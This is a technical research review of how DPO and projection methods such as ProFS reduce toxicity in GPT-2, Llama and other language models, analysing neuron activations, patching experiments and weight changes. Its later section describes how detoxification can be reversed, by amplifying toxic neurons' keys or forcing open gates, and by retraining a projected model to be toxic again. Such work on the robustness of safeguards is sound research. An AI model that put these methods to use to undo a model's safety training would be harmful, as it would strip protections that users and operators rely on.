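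A plot of layer 19 shows the model's residual streams before and after DPO along their average offset. The average difference between the streams defines this axis, so they must differ along it on average. But the streams also shifted in a consistent direction across prompts, and neuron 770 fired less after the shift.

Small changes can add up to a large offset if they point in the same direction. The 19 layers before this one contain 77,824 value vectors. If each contributes 0.00005 units along $\delta$, the total is 3.9 units. If the signs were random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.014 units.

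In their 2026 experiments, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found that, on a sample prompt, DPO made small changes to the hidden states across many tokens and layers. Across all the toxic texts, activations changed most in the neurons aligned with the probe and in those pointing the opposite way. DPO thus affects more than the toxic neurons, which is consistent with the finding by Yang and colleagues that plainly toxic neurons account for only a small part of its effect.

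### Why the value vectors move the other way

Lee and colleagues traced the offset to its source and found that most value vectors in the layers shortly before layer 19 had moved in the direction opposite to $\delta$. These changes still contribute to $\delta$ because the vectors' activations are usually negative, which reverses the direction of each change. Most neurons are inactive on any given input, and GELU gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation, such as $-0.05$ for a dot product of $-2$.

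The chain rule leads to the same result. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to an MLP layer's output. The gradient for a value vector $v_i$ is then $m_i g$, where $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, and a training step of size $\eta$ changes $v_i$ by $-\eta m_i g$. On the same input, this changes what the neuron writes by

$$m_i\,\Delta v_i=-\eta\,m_i^2\,g.$$

Because $m_i$ is squared, every neuron's contribution points along $-g$, the direction that lowers the loss. If $m_i$ is negative, the neuron's value vector must therefore move along $+g$.

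The optimizer may explain why idle neurons matter so much. Under plain gradient descent, a neuron with an activation of $-0.05$ contributes 400 times less than one with an activation of 1. With RMSprop, whose steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, the same neuron contributes only about 20 times less, and idle neurons far outnumber active ones.

A neuron that is idle on most inputs adds nearly the same small amount each time. An offset from idle neurons should therefore resemble a constant, much like the single steering vector that Raina and colleagues describe.

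In GPT-2, both methods edit value matrices. ProFS removes toxic directions from the neurons' outputs, while DPO slightly increases many neurons' output along the offset, which keeps toxic neurons in later layers from firing.

The effects could still overlap. Toxic neurons in later layers may fire partly in response to toxic content from earlier layers, in which case ProFS would also silence some of them. One could check for this overlap by measuring the activations of toxic neurons in a ProFS-edited model and the share of $\delta$ that lies in the toxic subspace.

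### Gates in Llama 2

In Llama 2, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, both of which depend on the residual stream:

$$m_i=f(x\cdot a_i)\,(x\cdot b_i).$$

The first factor is the gate. If it is close to zero, the neuron writes almost nothing, whatever the second factor is.

DPO lowered Llama 2's toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138, while perplexity rose from 6.1 to 6.6. Every parameter again kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its value before DPO. A neuron's activation in Llama 2 is the product of two factors, and both were smaller on average after training for the three toxic neurons that Lee and colleagues plot. Halving both factors, for example, would cut the activation to a quarter.

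In Llama 2, they did not find that earlier value vectors had moved against the offset, as they had in GPT-2, and they concluded that the model "turns off" toxic neurons through its gates. But the missing pattern doesn't rule out an offset. An idle neuron in Llama 2 can have a small positive or negative activation, because the second factor can have either sign. By the chain-rule argument, some value vectors would then move along the offset and others against it, even if all of them contributed to it. Something must also close the gates, and a shift in the residual stream is a plausible cause, because the gates' own weights have barely changed.

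### Why the weights change so little

Lee and colleagues conjecture that the weights stay close to their original values because DPO penalises departures from the original model. But the penalty depends only on output probabilities, not on the weights. Swapping two neurons in an MLP layer, along with their keys and values, would change many weights a lot but leave the output the same and the penalty at zero.

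The training settings are a simpler explanation. With a learning rate of one millionth and about 1,700 steps, a weight can change by only about 0.0017, even if every step moves it in the same direction.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found evidence against the conjecture in larger models. They compared the weights of publicly released models before and after preference training. DPO left 81.4% of the weights in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model unchanged to within 0.00001, and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. SimPO, which has no frozen reference model, left 86.5% unchanged in a version of Llama 3. In their experiments, penalizing departures from the original model had little effect on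 the share of weights left unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues think the main reason is that preference training usually uses text close to what the model would write. The detoxification pairs fit this description because GPT-2 wrote both texts in each pair.

The shares may overstate how many weights stay the same. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a low-precision number format in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart. A change smaller than that can disappear in rounding.

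The changes that remained were spread over all layers and had nearly full rank, 99.8% of the maximum in the smaller Tulu model. By contrast, ProFS can alter almost every entry of the value matrices it edits, but each edit to GPT-2 has rank at most 2. Rank counts weak directions as much as strong ones, so this comparison could miss a strong low-rank change within a full-rank update.

### The same neurons in 17 languages

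In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) repeated the DPO training with the same English pairs on mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters. They sampled 25 continuations for each toxic prompt in 17 languages. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

Of the 100 neurons most similar to a toxicity probe, 36 had positive average activations on toxic English prompts. After DPO, these 36 fired less in all 17 languages. Their value vectors often promote words with related meanings in several languages, such as English, Spanish and Russian words for sex.

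The training pairs contained only English, so the model could not have learned what non-toxic Korean or Hindi looks like. A shift away from the inputs that activate shared toxic neurons would explain both the improvement and why it varied across languages. Toxicity fell most in languages where mGPT represents sentences much as it represents their English translations (correlation 0.73).

Li and colleagues also found large reductions in toxicity in BLOOM, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Aya-23, but they studied the neurons mainly in mGPT. The detailed evidence for a bypass still comes mostly from small or older models, and even the 2026 experiments used GPT-2 and Gemma 2B.

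### Training only the value matrix

In principle, gradient training can change value vectors instead of bypassing them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attempted this in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, using a method called DINM. They wanted chat models to refuse harmful requests, including those that come with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training).

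1. Run a safe and an unsafe answer to the same harmful request through the model, and find the layer where their hidden states differ most.
2. Freeze everything except that layer's matrix of value vectors.
3. Train this matrix for ten steps to make the safe answer more likely, with a penalty for changing the answer to an ordinary question.

Wang and colleagues compared DINM with supervised tuning and DPO on Mistral 7B. They measured the "toxicity" of the edited layer by the average cosine similarity between its value vectors and a toxicity probe. Supervised tuning and DPO left this average almost unchanged but shifted the activations that enter the value matrix. DINM reduced the average by 2.72% and did not shift the activations. They infer that supervised tuning and DPO bypass the toxic weights while DINM partly erases them, though they call this mechanism hypothetical.

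There is no shift because DINM freezes all the weights that determine the matrix's input, so it cannot change that input for a given text. ProFS likewise cannot change the input to the first layer it edits.

The 2.72% reduction is also hard to interpret because it is an average over thousands of value vectors, most of which probably have little to do with toxicity. It doesn't show whether the most toxic ones changed. Such a small reduction seems unlikely to explain why the share of safe answers rose from 49% to 94% when both the request and the jailbreak were new. Part of the improvement came from a short instruction that DINM appends to every request.

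For Mistral, the edited matrix was always in the last layer. DINM could therefore have trained that layer to produce refusals without removing much harmful content. The sample answers suggest this, since the edited model often repeats the same sentence about illegality over and over.

The DPO model in this comparison may not be typical either. It answered 6% of trivia questions correctly, down from 51% for the original Mistral.

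### Unsafe inputs and the null space

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) give another account of how DPO changes a model. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each instruction combines a task with something to perform it on. Whether an instruction is unsafe depends on the combination, not on either part alone, just as "design" is harmless with "a cycle" but not with "a bomb". They then used supervised tuning, DPO or unlearning to make the models answer unsafe instructions with a special "null" token.

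They focused on the first matrix of the MLP layer, which contains the key vectors. Let $W$ be this matrix before safety training and $\Delta W$ the change. For an input $x$, the new output is

$$(W+\Delta W)x=Wx+\Delta W x.$$

Jain and colleagues found that $\Delta W x$ is close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones. They also found that it lies mostly in the null space of $W^\top$, the set of directions perpendicular to every output of $W$.

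In the equation, the old output $Wx$ remains, and the update adds a component that $W$ could not have produced. Their summary, that safety training moves unsafe inputs into the null space of the weights, could wrongly suggest that $W$ now returns zero for these inputs.

A small example shows how this differs from a projection. Let the first input coordinate stand for safe content and the second for unsafe content:

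$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Input | Original output, $Wx$ | After safety training, $(W+\Delta W)x$ | After projection, $(I-P)Wx$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, $(1,0)$ | $(1,0,0)$ | $(1,0,0)$ | $(1,0,0)$ |
| Unsafe, $(0,1)$ | $(0,1,0)$ | $(0,1,2)$ | $(0,0,0)$ |

The original matrix always outputs zero in the third coordinate. After safety training, a non-zero value there marks the input as unsafe, and later layers can respond with a refusal. Projection removes the unsafe content but doesn't mark the input as unsafe.

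The null space is large, which is one reason for caution. In a standard MLP layer, the first matrix has four times as many outputs as inputs, so at least three quarters of the output dimensions lie outside its range. Even a random update would fall mostly into the null space. The comparison with ordinary instruction tuning is therefore important, because its updates lay much less in the null space than those from safety training.

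Jain and colleagues also added different multiples of $\Delta W$ to the original weights. Larger multiples separated safe and unsafe inputs more strongly while hardly affecting behavior on safe inputs. Similar analyses of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models supported their account, but Jain and colleagues isolated DPO's effect only in the artificial language.

Differences in training data could explain why the update in Jain and colleagues' models responds mainly to unsafe inputs, while the one in GPT-2 is a nearly constant offset. Jain and colleagues trained their models to treat safe and unsafe instructions differently. The detoxification pairs have no such contrast between prompts, so training on them does little to make the update depend on the prompt.

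In both cases, the model can still produce its old output if an input doesn't trigger the change. Jain and colleagues found that $\Delta W$ had almost no effect on successful jailbreaks, so the model processed them much like safe inputs. A projection doesn't depend on the input in this way, because it limits what the neurons in an edited layer can write for any prompt.

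## Interventions on neurons: how much of DPO's effect is a bypass

Andrew Lee and colleagues found that toxic neurons fire less after DPO. That doesn't establish how much of the fall in toxicity comes from those neurons, because many other activations change as well. In a 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues, including Lee, set activations by hand and measured the effect on the output. They found that the most toxic neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model.

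### Copying activations from the tuned model

The main tool is activation patching, running one model while replacing some of its activations with those of another. In *Beyond Toxic Neurons*, an early version of the work, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) copied activations from a DPO-tuned GPT-2 medium into the original model. If DPO worked only by quietening toxic neurons, this change alone should make the original as non-toxic as the tuned model, whether an offset in the residual stream or something else had quietened them.

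They classed 128 neurons as toxic, choosing those whose value vectors are most similar to the toxicity probe. This count is generous, because the tokens nearest to these vectors stop being toxic at around the 60th vector (those nearest to the 62nd include "Frenchman", "youngster" and "champ"). Only 36 of the 128 neurons had positive activations before DPO.

| Change to the original GPT-2 | Toxicity | Share of DPO's reduction |
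|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 0% |
| Patch all 128 toxic neurons | 0.404 | 20% |
| Patch the 36 with positive activations | 0.409 | 18% |
| Set all 128 to zero | 0.409 | 18% |
| Set the 36 to zero | 0.398 | 22% |
| Full DPO | 0.208 | 100% |

Even switching the toxic neurons off completely achieves less than a quarter of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Switching off all 128 reduces toxicity slightly less than switching off the 36. A toxic neuron with a negative activation makes toxic tokens less likely, and setting it to zero removes this benefit.

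In 2025, the team repeated the test with the 256 most toxic neurons in each of four models: GPT-2 medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. DPO lowered Llama's toxicity from 0.496 to 0.241. Patching the toxic neurons lowered it only to 0.488, about 3% of DPO's reduction. Those 256 neurons make up 0.06% of Llama's MLP neurons, so each has roughly 50 times its proportional share of the effect, but there are too few of them to explain the rest.

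### Why the estimates for GPT-2 differ

The team's earlier papers also give shares of 31.8% and 4.9% for GPT-2. Both come from a calculation rather than from patching. For each neuron $i$, the calculation compares what it writes along the toxicity probe's weight vector $w$ before and after DPO:

$$\Delta_i=\big(m_i^{\mathrm{before}}v_i^{\mathrm{before}}-m_i^{\mathrm{after}}v_i^{\mathrm{after}}\big)\cdot\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

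A positive $\Delta_i$ means the neuron contributes less toxicity after DPO. The toxic neurons' share of the total reduction is the sum of their $\Delta_i$ divided by the sum over all neurons.

*Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, a 2024 workshop paper by the same team, attributed 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity to toxic neurons. *Beyond Toxic Neurons* attributed 4.9% to them, but counted only the most toxic neurons with positive activations. The definition of "toxic" probably explains most of the difference. If the workshop paper counted every positively activated neuron whose value vector points even slightly towards the probe, a share of about a third is plausible. In *Beyond Toxic Neurons*, such neurons are one of two groups that together account for 69.1% of the reduction.

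For the 36 positively activated toxic neurons, the calculation gives 4.9% but patching gives 18%. The calculation includes only what a neuron writes directly along the probe. Patching also captures the neuron's influence on later layers, and the toxicity classifier is especially sensitive to the swear words that some of these neurons promote. The bypass account is a claim about what causes the drop in toxicity, so patching is the better test of it.

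### Four neurons along one toxic direction

A neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity can still promote toxic words when its activation is negative. For example, neuron 1882 of layer 10 in GPT-2 promotes words such as "stabilized" and "helps" when its activation is positive, but "maniac", "thug" and swear words when it is negative.

Changes in activation can thus lower toxicity in four ways, and Yang and colleagues sort neurons into four groups, one for each way. The made-up layer below has one neuron from each group. A neuron's component is the extent of its value vector along the toxic direction, and its toxic contribution is that component times its activation.

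| Group | Component | Activation, before and after | Contribution, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic vector, positive activation | 2 | 0.8 to 0.6 | 1.6 to 1.2 |
| Toxic vector, negative activation | 1 | −0.1 to −0.15 | −0.1 to −0.15 |
| Anti-toxic vector, positive activation | −1 | 0.3 to 0.4 | −0.3 to −0.4 |
| Anti-toxic vector, negative activation | −1.5 | −0.2 to −0.05 | 0.3 to 0.075 |
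| Total | | | 1.5 to 0.725 |

These small, DPO-like shifts halve the total without silencing any neuron. Patching only the most toxic neuron would lower the total to 1.1 and achieve about half of the full reduction. In a real model, tens of thousands of neurons contribute, so any one neuron's share is far smaller.

Projection sets all four components to zero, so the total is 0 whatever the activations are. This also removes the contributions of −0.1 and −0.3, which were counteracting toxicity. DPO makes those two contributions more negative instead.

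The activation of −0.2 is possible in Llama but not in GPT-2, where GELU never falls below about −0.17. Negative activations are also more common in GPT-2, where on average 87% of neurons have one, compared with about 50% in the other three models. This supports the previous section's explanation of why earlier value vectors moved against the offset in GPT-2, while Lee and colleagues saw no such pattern in Llama 2.

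### Patching the four groups

Each group contains only neurons whose toxic contribution fell after DPO. In GPT-2, Yang and colleagues patched the groups separately and together, setting each neuron to its average activation in the tuned model.

| Groups patched in GPT-2 | Toxicity | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic vector, positive activation | 0.335 | 48% |
| Anti-toxic vector, negative activation | 0.410 | 18% |
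| Toxic vector, negative activation | 0.413 | 16% |
| The two groups that write toxic content | 0.239 | 87% |
| Those two and toxic vectors with negative activations | 0.193 | 106% |
| All four groups | 0.114 | 138% |

The groups reinforce one another. The two that write toxic content lower the score by 0.118 and 0.043 separately, but by 0.214 together, which is more than their sum of 0.161. A group's share of DPO's effect therefore depends on which other groups are shifted with it. The most toxic neurons might also matter more than their small figures suggest once the other neurons have shifted. One could test this by restoring only these neurons' original activations in the tuned model and measuring how much toxicity returns.

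The patched model differs from the tuned one because each patched neuron has the same activation for all prompts, so it no longer responds to the text. Patching hardly changed perplexity, but it lowered the overlap between the model's continuations and real Wikipedia text (an F1 score) from 0.193 to 0.171. After DPO, the score was 0.195.

### Neurons that move the other way

In GPT-2, DPO reduced the toxic contributions of about 57,500 neurons but increased those of about 40,800. The split was closer to even in the larger models. The 2025 experiments patched the two groups separately.

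| Model | Neurons whose contribution fell | Original toxicity | After DPO | Those neurons patched | Other neurons patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 58% | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.139 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.536 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.686 |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 0.507 | 0.221 | 0.138 | 0.611 |

DPO's effect is thus the net result of large changes in opposite directions that partly cancel. Patching all four groups can reduce toxicity more than DPO itself does because it leaves out the neurons whose changes increase toxicity.

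Yang and colleagues conclude that the combined effects of the four groups replicate DPO. But they selected the neurons in these groups because their toxic contributions fell, and patching such neurons would lower toxicity even if DPO had shifted activations at random. About half of the random shifts would reduce toxic contributions by chance, and the test would include only those. Since the value vectors barely change, any neuron whose toxic contribution falls must also belong to one of the four groups, depending on the signs of its component and activation, so the groups are not separate mechanisms discovered in the data.

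A fairer replication would patch all the neurons at once, including those that got worse. The Llama result suggests that even this might fall short of DPO. Patching only the helpful neurons in Llama achieved 85% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, so the rest may depend on attention heads or on how activations vary with the prompt, and the patch reproduces neither.

Yang and colleagues call the shifts "largely random", and they do look nearly random with respect to toxicity. The correlation between a neuron's shift and its similarity to the probe was no higher than 0.004 in any of the four models. This fits DPO's loss, which depends only on output probabilities and so does not specifically target toxic neurons.

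Along a toxic direction, projecting out a neuron's component has the same effect as lowering its activation to zero. The implied shift is as large as the original activation, so the two would have a correlation of 1 across neurons. Under DPO, the correlation between shift and original activation ranged from 0.03 in Llama to 0.35 in Mistral. Yang and colleagues attribute even this to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme values to be less extreme when measured again.

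Both methods act on tens of thousands of neurons, most of which have no obvious link to toxicity, so in this respect they are more alike than the bypass account suggested. ProFS edits 40,960 value vectors when it covers layers 15 to 24 of GPT-2. But projection removes each neuron's toxic component exactly, while DPO shifts each neuron's activation a little, often in the wrong direction.

This account is also compatible with the single steering direction that Raina and colleagues found in Llama 2, because they measured the final hidden state, where many irregular changes can add up to one consistent shift.

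### An edit that imitates DPO

To test their account, Yang and colleagues designed an edit that lowers toxicity without training or any data from a DPO-tuned model. It uses the probe to determine whether a neuron is writing toxic content on average. If so, the edit moves the neuron's activation slightly towards zero. If the neuron is writing against toxicity, the edit moves its activation slightly away from zero. With $c_i$ for the neuron's contribution along the probe and $\alpha$ for the size of the adjustment, the rule amounts to

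$$c_i\;\mapsto\;c_i-\alpha\,\lvert c_i\rvert.$$

Every edited contribution therefore becomes less toxic. A second setting, $\beta$, is the fraction of neurons to edit in each group, starting with those most similar to the probe.

Adjusting 55% of the neurons by 1% ($\alpha=0.01$) was enough to match or beat DPO in all four models. Toxicity was 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral.

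Such small changes could be effective because toxic and anti-toxic contributions largely cancel. If the toxic ones add up to 100 and the anti-toxic ones to −98.5, the total is 1.5. Lowering the toxic ones by 1% gives 99, and strengthening the anti-toxic ones by 1% gives −99.485, so the total becomes −0.485.

But the results do not entirely fit this explanation. If contributions added up, a 5% adjustment would have about five times the effect of a 1% adjustment. In Llama, adjusting half of the neurons by 5% lowered toxicity only to 0.299, a smaller reduction than adjusting 55% of them by 1% produced. Adjusting more neurons had a much stronger effect, with toxicity falling to 0.045 when 80% of them were adjusted by 1%.

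The edit had little effect on perplexity. In Llama, the edit raised perplexity from 7.0 to 7.1, but DPO doubled it to 14.7, even though Yang and colleagues had added a penalty to DPO's loss to prevent this. The DPO-tuned Llama must therefore differ from the original in more than its toxicity. However, the edit lowered the overlap with Wikipedia text by 5% to 13%, while DPO changed it by less than 2%.

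The edit works about as well without a probe. Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with a direction computed by subtracting the average embedding of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome" from that of five swear words.

The edit shows that small shifts in many neurons are enough to detoxify these models. It is weaker evidence that DPO works this way, because the edit moves every chosen neuron in the direction that reduces toxicity, while DPO moves nearly half of all neurons in the direction that increases it.

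### Silencing 500 toxic value vectors

Duan and colleagues, who developed the GLOSS projection method, also tested whether toxicity depends on a few neurons. They ranked the value vectors of GPT-2 medium and Qwen3 0.6B by similarity to a toxicity probe, then multiplied the activations of the top vectors by factors between 0 and 0.8 while the models completed the challenge prompts. Zeroing the activations of the top 500 lowered the Detoxify score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3. ProFS lowered GPT-2's score on the same classifier by 0.21.

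Duan and colleagues say the effect is small because the remaining vectors can reconstruct the toxic content through linear combinations. This could mean that other neurons were already writing most of it, or that they change their activations to compensate for the silenced ones. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Establishing compensation would require recording the other neurons' activations before and after the silencing.

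GPT-2 has 4,096 value vectors per layer in a space of 1,024 dimensions, so a removed vector can almost always be written as a combination of the others. The more important question is whether the activations that occur in practice produce such a combination. The patching results suggest that they do, since many neurons outside the most toxic ones contribute to toxic output.

Silencing every highly ranked vector probably also understates the role of the toxic neurons because, as in the patching experiment, some of these neurons have negative activations and were making the output less toxic.

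In another test, Duan and colleagues multiplied the positive activations of toxic vectors by ten, and toxicity rose rapidly. Raising the activations of toxic neurons can therefore cause toxic output, even though these neurons account for only a small share of DPO's effect and a model can produce plenty of toxic output without them.

Duan and colleagues take these results as a reason to project out a whole subspace instead of deleting individual vectors. In the four-neuron example, silencing the most toxic neuron does not stop the anti-toxic vector with a negative activation from adding 0.3 units of toxic content. Projection removes that content too.

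The value vectors that write toxic content survive DPO, as the bypass account holds. But keeping a few especially toxic neurons from firing accounts for only a small part of DPO's reduction in toxicity, which weakens that account. Most of the measured effect comes from modest changes in the activations of many other neurons.

### Several toxic directions

All these neuron counts depend on a single toxic direction, while ProFS deletes at least two. Yang and colleagues tried to extend their analysis to a subspace in GPT-2. Like Lee and colleagues, they took three directions from the 128 most toxic value vectors. In their analysis, these directions corresponded to swear words, milder insults and sexual terms.

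Most neurons could no longer be classified as toxic or anti-toxic, because 74.7% of value vectors pointed towards at least one of the three directions and away from at least one other. After DPO, 74.3% of neurons wrote less along one direction and more along another. Yang and colleagues therefore kept the single probe and left the subspace for later work.

Both percentages are almost exactly what chance would produce. A random vector is equally likely to point towards or away from each of three perpendicular directions. The probability that all three signs agree is $2\times(1/2)^3=1/4$, so 75% of random vectors would have mixed signs. So for most neurons, mixed signs need not reflect a meaningful relationship to different kinds of toxicity.

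The two percentages are similar because DPO hardly changes value vectors, so it can only scale a neuron's contributions along all axes by the same factor. Suppose a neuron has components of 2 along the swear-word axis and −1 along the insult axis, and DPO lowers its activation from 0.5 to 0.3. Its contributions change from $(1.0,\,-0.5)$ to $(0.6,\,-0.3)$, so it promotes swear words less but also counteracts insults less. Projection sets both contributions to zero. DPO can still reduce both kinds of toxicity overall, but only by combining changes in different neurons.

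The probe has limits even for one direction. Yang and colleagues trained it on the last layer's residual stream and applied it to every layer. They found that toxic contributions fell most in later layers, but note that this may be partly due to where the probe was trained. An early neuron could also reduce toxicity without writing anything along the probe, for instance by keeping a toxic neuron in a later layer from firing. The calculation would attribute that reduction to the later neuron. The counts of helpful and harmful neurons therefore describe what each neuron writes along one direction, which can differ from its full effect on the output.

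## Reversal and robustness: what can be undone after each method

DPO leaves toxic value vectors in place, while ProFS deletes part of them. Whether toxicity returns more easily after DPO or ProFS depends on how it returns. The owner might try to restore the original weights, someone else might alter the model slightly until it is toxic again, or a user might find a prompt that the detoxification doesn't cover.

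### Restoring the original weights

The matrix $I-P$ has no inverse, because it sends every vector in the toxic subspace to zero. For any matrix $A$ of the same size as $W$,

$$(I-P)(W+PA)=(I-P)W.$$

Infinitely many original matrices therefore produce the same edited matrix, so no one can recover the original from the edited weights alone.

The missing directions can still be identified from the edited weights, because the matrix can no longer produce any output along them. For GPT-2 medium with $k=2$, each edited layer loses 8,192 numbers, which are the amounts that each of its 4,096 neurons used to write along each of the two directions.

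An owner who plans ahead can store these numbers cheaply. The deleted part factors into two thin matrices,

$$PW=SC,\qquad C=S^\top W,$$

where the columns of $S$ are the toxic directions $s_1$ and $s_2$. $S$ has 2,048 entries and $C$ has 8,192. Adding $SC$ to the edited matrix restores $W$, apart from rounding errors.

An owner can also subtract a DPO update if they have the original weights or a saved copy of the update. For larger models, Uppaal and colleagues trained low-rank updates called adapters, which take less space than full updates. At their rank of 64, the adapter for a matrix of GPT-2's size would still be 32 times as large as the ProFS record.

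| What the owner keeps for one value matrix | Numbers to store |
|---|---|
| The original matrix, or a full DPO update | 4,194,304 |
| A rank-64 DPO adapter | 327,680 |
| The part that ProFS deletes, with $k=2$ | 10,240 |

For layers 15 to 24 together, the ProFS record is 102,400 numbers, or about 0.4 megabytes at four bytes each.

Without such a record, the original weights can't be recovered after DPO either, because the tuned weights are the sum of the original weights and the training update, which can't be separated from the sum alone. So projection's lack of an inverse makes little practical difference to the owner, and none for GPT-2, whose original weights anyone can download.

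Only complete deletion loses information. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* writes its edit of hidden states as $I-\beta P$, where $\beta$ sets the strength. For any $\beta$ below 1, this matrix has an inverse:

$$(I-\beta P)^{-1}=I+\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,P.$$

With $\beta=0.9$, a tenth of the toxic component remains, and multiplying that remainder by ten restores all of it.

### Amplifying toxic neurons after DPO

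Lee and colleagues tested whether they could reactivate the toxic weights that remain after DPO. In the DPO-tuned GPT-2, they lengthened the key vectors of the seven neurons whose value vectors are most similar to the toxicity probe by a factor of ten. In Llama 2, they either forced open the gates of eight toxic neurons or tripled the other factor in the activation.

| Model and change | Untreated | After DPO | After the change | Share of DPO's reduction undone |
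|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, longer keys | 0.453 | 0.208 | 0.458 | 102% |
| Llama 2, open gates | 0.359 | 0.138 | 0.217 | 36% |
| Llama 2, tripled factor | 0.359 | 0.138 | 0.244 | 48% |

The method reverted GPT-2 to its toxic behavior, but more than half of DPO's reduction in toxicity remained in Llama 2. The abstract's claim that the method reverts the models is therefore accurate only for GPT-2.

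Amplifying the toxic neurons in the DPO-tuned GPT-2 hardly changed its perplexity on Wikipedia text (23.34 before, 23.30 after), probably because these neurons seldom fire on such text. A quality check on ordinary text would not detect the tampering. The untreated model has a perplexity of 21.7, so the amplification did not restore the original GPT-2. DPO's changes are still present, but the amplified neurons override them.

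Seven neurons can cancel DPO's whole effect because amplification can push a neuron far beyond its original activation. This is possible even though toxic neurons account for less than a quarter of DPO's effect in patching experiments. For example, if the residual stream's dot product with a toxic key is 0.2 after DPO, the activation is 0.12. Making the key ten times longer raises the dot product to 2 and the activation to 1.95, about 17 times as high.

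A useful control would amplify the same seven neurons in the untreated GPT-2. If its toxicity rose well above 0.458, DPO would still be giving some protection in the amplified DPO model.

Lee and colleagues explain the result differently, arguing that longer keys enlarge the region of inputs that activate a toxic neuron, so that the residual stream passes through it again. But their formula defines this region as the inputs for which $x\cdot k$ is positive, and multiplying $k$ by ten doesn't change the sign. By that definition, the residual stream must already have been passing through the region before the scaling, but activating the neuron only weakly.

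Their explanation could still hold if we include the bias terms that the formula leaves out. A neuron with a dot product of 2 and a bias of −3 has a total input of −1 and does not fire. With the longer key, the total is 17, and the neuron fires strongly.

### The same change after projection

After projection, such a change cannot restore writing along the deleted directions. Let $s$ be any direction in the toxic subspace, and let $m_i'$ be the activations after someone has tampered with the keys or gates. Since $s^\top P=s^\top$, the layer's output along $s$ is

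$$s^\top\sum_i m_i'(I-P)v_i=\sum_i m_i'\,(s^\top v_i-s^\top v_i)=0.$$

This holds for any activations, so it covers every change upstream of the value matrix.

But the result concerns only two directions, and a projected value vector can still promote toxic words through its other components. Suppose a value vector has a dot product of 5 with the embedding of a swear word, and 4 of those 5 units come from the toxic subspace, which projection removes. At an activation of 0.5, the original neuron adds 2.5 to the word's score and the projected one adds 0.5. Raising the activation to 5 makes the projected neuron add 5, twice the original neuron's contribution before any treatment. Whether amplification works on a projected model therefore depends on how much of each toxic value vector lies outside the subspace.

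The result also depends on which layers the edit covers. Lee and colleagues list seven examples of toxic value vectors, probably the seven they amplified. Three of them are in layers 12 and 13. If ProFS edits layers 15 to 24, it leaves those three intact, and amplifying them would have the same direct effect as in an unprojected model. Starting the edit at layer 11 would cover all seven.

ProFS removes a different subspace from each edited layer, so layer 20 can still write along a direction removed from layer 19. GLOSS (Duan et al.) avoids this by using a single subspace shared across layers.

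### What projection doesn't remove

After ProFS, GPT-2 still has a toxicity of 26.8%, which is 56% of its original score, so the edited model can produce toxic text without any tampering.

Much of the toxicity that remains after projection likely comes from parts of the model that projection doesn't touch. Inaccurate estimates of the subspace are probably not the main cause. When Duan and colleagues raised the number of pairs for GLOSS from 500 to 2,000, toxicity barely changed. It went from 0.253 to 0.250 on Qwen3 8B and from 0.214 to 0.217 on Qwen3 14B.

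Those parts include the token embeddings, the attention heads and the early MLP layers. Attention heads can copy information from earlier words, so an insult in the prompt can still influence what the model generates next. They also seem to matter for toxicity, since Toxification Reversal steers only the attention heads and lowers GPT-2's toxicity about as much as ProFS does.

Deleting more can damage the model's language ability. On Qwen3 14B, Duan and colleagues found that removing larger subspaces reduced toxicity further but raised perplexity, and that starting the edit in the early layers badly damaged the model's predictions. When Uppaal and colleagues left the corpus mean unprotected, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but the model wrote nonsense.

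Projection also leaves token scores unchanged for any hidden state perpendicular to the deleted subspace. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* presents this as a benefit because it preserves normal behavior. The same property limits detoxification, because perpendicular states that lead to toxic text keep their scores too.

### Further training

ProFS edits the weights once and does not constrain later training. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's output and $m$ is the list of its neurons' activations, one step of plain gradient descent changes the value matrix by $-\eta\,g\,m^\top$. Along a deleted direction $s$, the change is

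$$s^\top\Delta W=-\eta\,(s\cdot g)\,m^\top.$$

This is zero only if the gradient has no component along $s$. Training on toxic text would probably keep pushing the output towards toxic words, so the changes would add up. Training on harmless text might also make changes along $s$, but with less consistent signs.

An owner who fine-tunes a projected model could apply the projection again afterwards, which takes one matrix multiplication per layer. Someone who has downloaded the weights to make the model toxic won't reapply it.

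Retraining a model to be toxic again may not take longer after projection than after DPO, even though projection deletes the toxic components. In GPT-2, DPO more than halved toxicity without moving any weight by more than about 0.0017. Small, coordinated changes might raise a projected model's toxicity just as efficiently, without rebuilding the original value vectors. An experiment is needed to measure how much the deletion slows retraining.

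### Tests under attack

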